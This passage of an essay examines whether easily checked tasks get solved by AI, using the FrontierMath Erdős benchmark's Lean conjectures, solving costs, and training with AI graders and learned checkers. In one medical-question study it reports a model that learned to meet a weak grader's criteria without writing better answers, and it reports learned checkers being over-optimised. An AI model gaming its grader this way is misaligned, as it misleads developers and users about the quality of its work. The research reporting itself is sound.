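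The condition "possible to solve" makes the law hard to refute. If AI hasn't solved an easily checked task, a defender of the law can say that the task is impossible or that AI will solve it later. Factoring a composite number, for example, is always possible in one sense, because the factors exist. But if no fast algorithm exists, neither AI nor anyone else will factor a number with thousands of digits chosen to be hard. "Possible" would then have to mean "possible with a practical amount of work", and for most open problems nobody knows in advance whether they meet that condition.

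Wei's more testable prediction, made in July 2025, is that problems with all five properties will be solved within a few years if they can be solved at all. The prediction doesn't cover factoring, because checking a wrong factor doesn't show how close it is to a right one. His example is packing 11 hexagons. A scoring program can't confirm that a packing is the smallest possible, so the example has all five properties only if "solving" means improving on the record, as AlphaEvolve did.

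### Sixty-eight open problems

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a good case for examining the law because its problems were open when the benchmark was made and a computer checks every solution. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that earlier benchmarks of open problems asked for an object that a program could test, such as a graph or a polynomial. Most open problems instead call for a proof of a general statement. The requested object may also not exist, and Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems in its earlier collection are unsolvable for such reasons.

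The new benchmark has 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose them for their interest and difficulty. Each is stated in Lean, and a solver can submit a proof of the conjecture or of its negation, so a false conjecture is still a solvable task. A few might be neither provable nor disprovable from Lean's axioms, so nobody can guarantee that every task is solvable.

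The preparation consisted of stating the conjectures. Google DeepMind's collection already contained 50 of the statements, and Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, which Bloom reviewed. The same statements can be reused for any number of solvers. Adamczewski and Bloom contrast this with First Proof, a project in which 30 experts reviewed 39 proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Each proof needed two or three referees, or about 80 to 120 reviews in all, and the project will have to repeat this work for every new AI system. But its referees could also judge originality and clarity, which Lean can't check.

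Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a first run in which five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, disproving one for $218 and proving the other for $247. The other four models solved none.

Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. Across all attempts, it solved five of the 68 conjectures. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per conjecture solved. Reporting only the successes can therefore make solving look much cheaper than it is.

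The score is low partly because making proofs easy to check takes extra work. When an OpenAI model disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about distances between points, its argument was 18 pages long. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the 18-page proof could cite. A model might find a correct proof of one of the 68 conjectures and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Lean makes proofs much easier to check, but it does so partly by shifting work to the solver.

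According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts. OpenAI hasn't shown how much computing those solutions took, so they are weak evidence of what Astra could do for $300. But going from none to a quarter in about two months after the first run, on problems chosen for their difficulty, is good evidence for Wei's claim. It also suggests that a continuous reward isn't essential, since Lean rejects a proof that is nearly right. The other 51 conjectures aren't evidence against the law yet, because it has no deadline and nobody knows how hard they are.

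### Progress with weaker checks

Developers also train models on tasks without a reliable checker, often by having an AI model grade answers against a marking scheme. The results depend on the quality of both the scheme and the grader. Gupta and Joshi report that models scored 35.9 on HealthBench when trained with schemes written using reference answers, and 32.0 when the schemes were written without them.

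In another study of medical questions, a weak grader became less reliable during training. Of the criteria it newly credited, the share that the answers didn't actually meet rose from 39% to 65%. Training with a strong grader avoided this, but AI judges that didn't see the marking scheme preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the questions. The trained model had apparently got better at meeting the criteria without writing better answers overall, which a more accurate grader can't fix.

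Proofs in ordinary language are a more promising case. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model trained to grade proofs by finding problems in them. The grader may report problems that don't exist, so a second check examines whether its criticisms are justified. Training also rewards the model that writes the proofs for earning high grades, and for finding and correcting its own mistakes before it finishes. As the proofs improve, they become harder to grade, so the developers use more computing power to check the difficult ones and train a better grader on the verdicts, without asking people to mark the proofs.

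The developers report strong results in competition mathematics, where a proof can't simply be compared with an answer key. Their method resembles Christiano's proposal, in which AI looks for flaws and each one is then confirmed, except that here AI also does the confirming. If the grader and its second check both miss the same kind of error, more computing won't reveal it.

Reddy and Karmakar show the danger of relying on a learned checker in a small experiment with programs built from six simple operations. A sound checker ran each program, while a learned one judged it by which operations it contained. When each checker picked the best of 2,048 programs, the sound checker's picks scored 0.83 on average and the learned checker's scored 0.10. The learned checker's picks were best when it chose from about 512 programs, and they got worse as the number grew. In a larger version of the experiment,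 the scores of its picks levelled off instead of falling.

A little reliable checking can make a weak checker much more useful. In one method that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model treats its most common answer to each problem as correct, which can reinforce its mistakes. Adding a Lean check of that answer produced nearly the same average score as training with the real answers (35.40 versus 35.56). Reddy and Karmakar trained a model with a learned checker. Updating the checker with real test results for 10% of the programs kept the model's true score six times as high as it was with an unchanged checker.

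This makes Wei's law a poor guide to which tasks will stay out of AI's reach, but doesn't contradict it, because the law doesn't say that AI will fail at tasks that are hard to check. A task that needs thirty referees today may have a usable automatic grader in a few years, if developers have enough reliable verdicts to train one. They can get more verdicts on proofs by spending more on computing, but would have to wait years for each verdict on Wei's diet of bison and broccoli.
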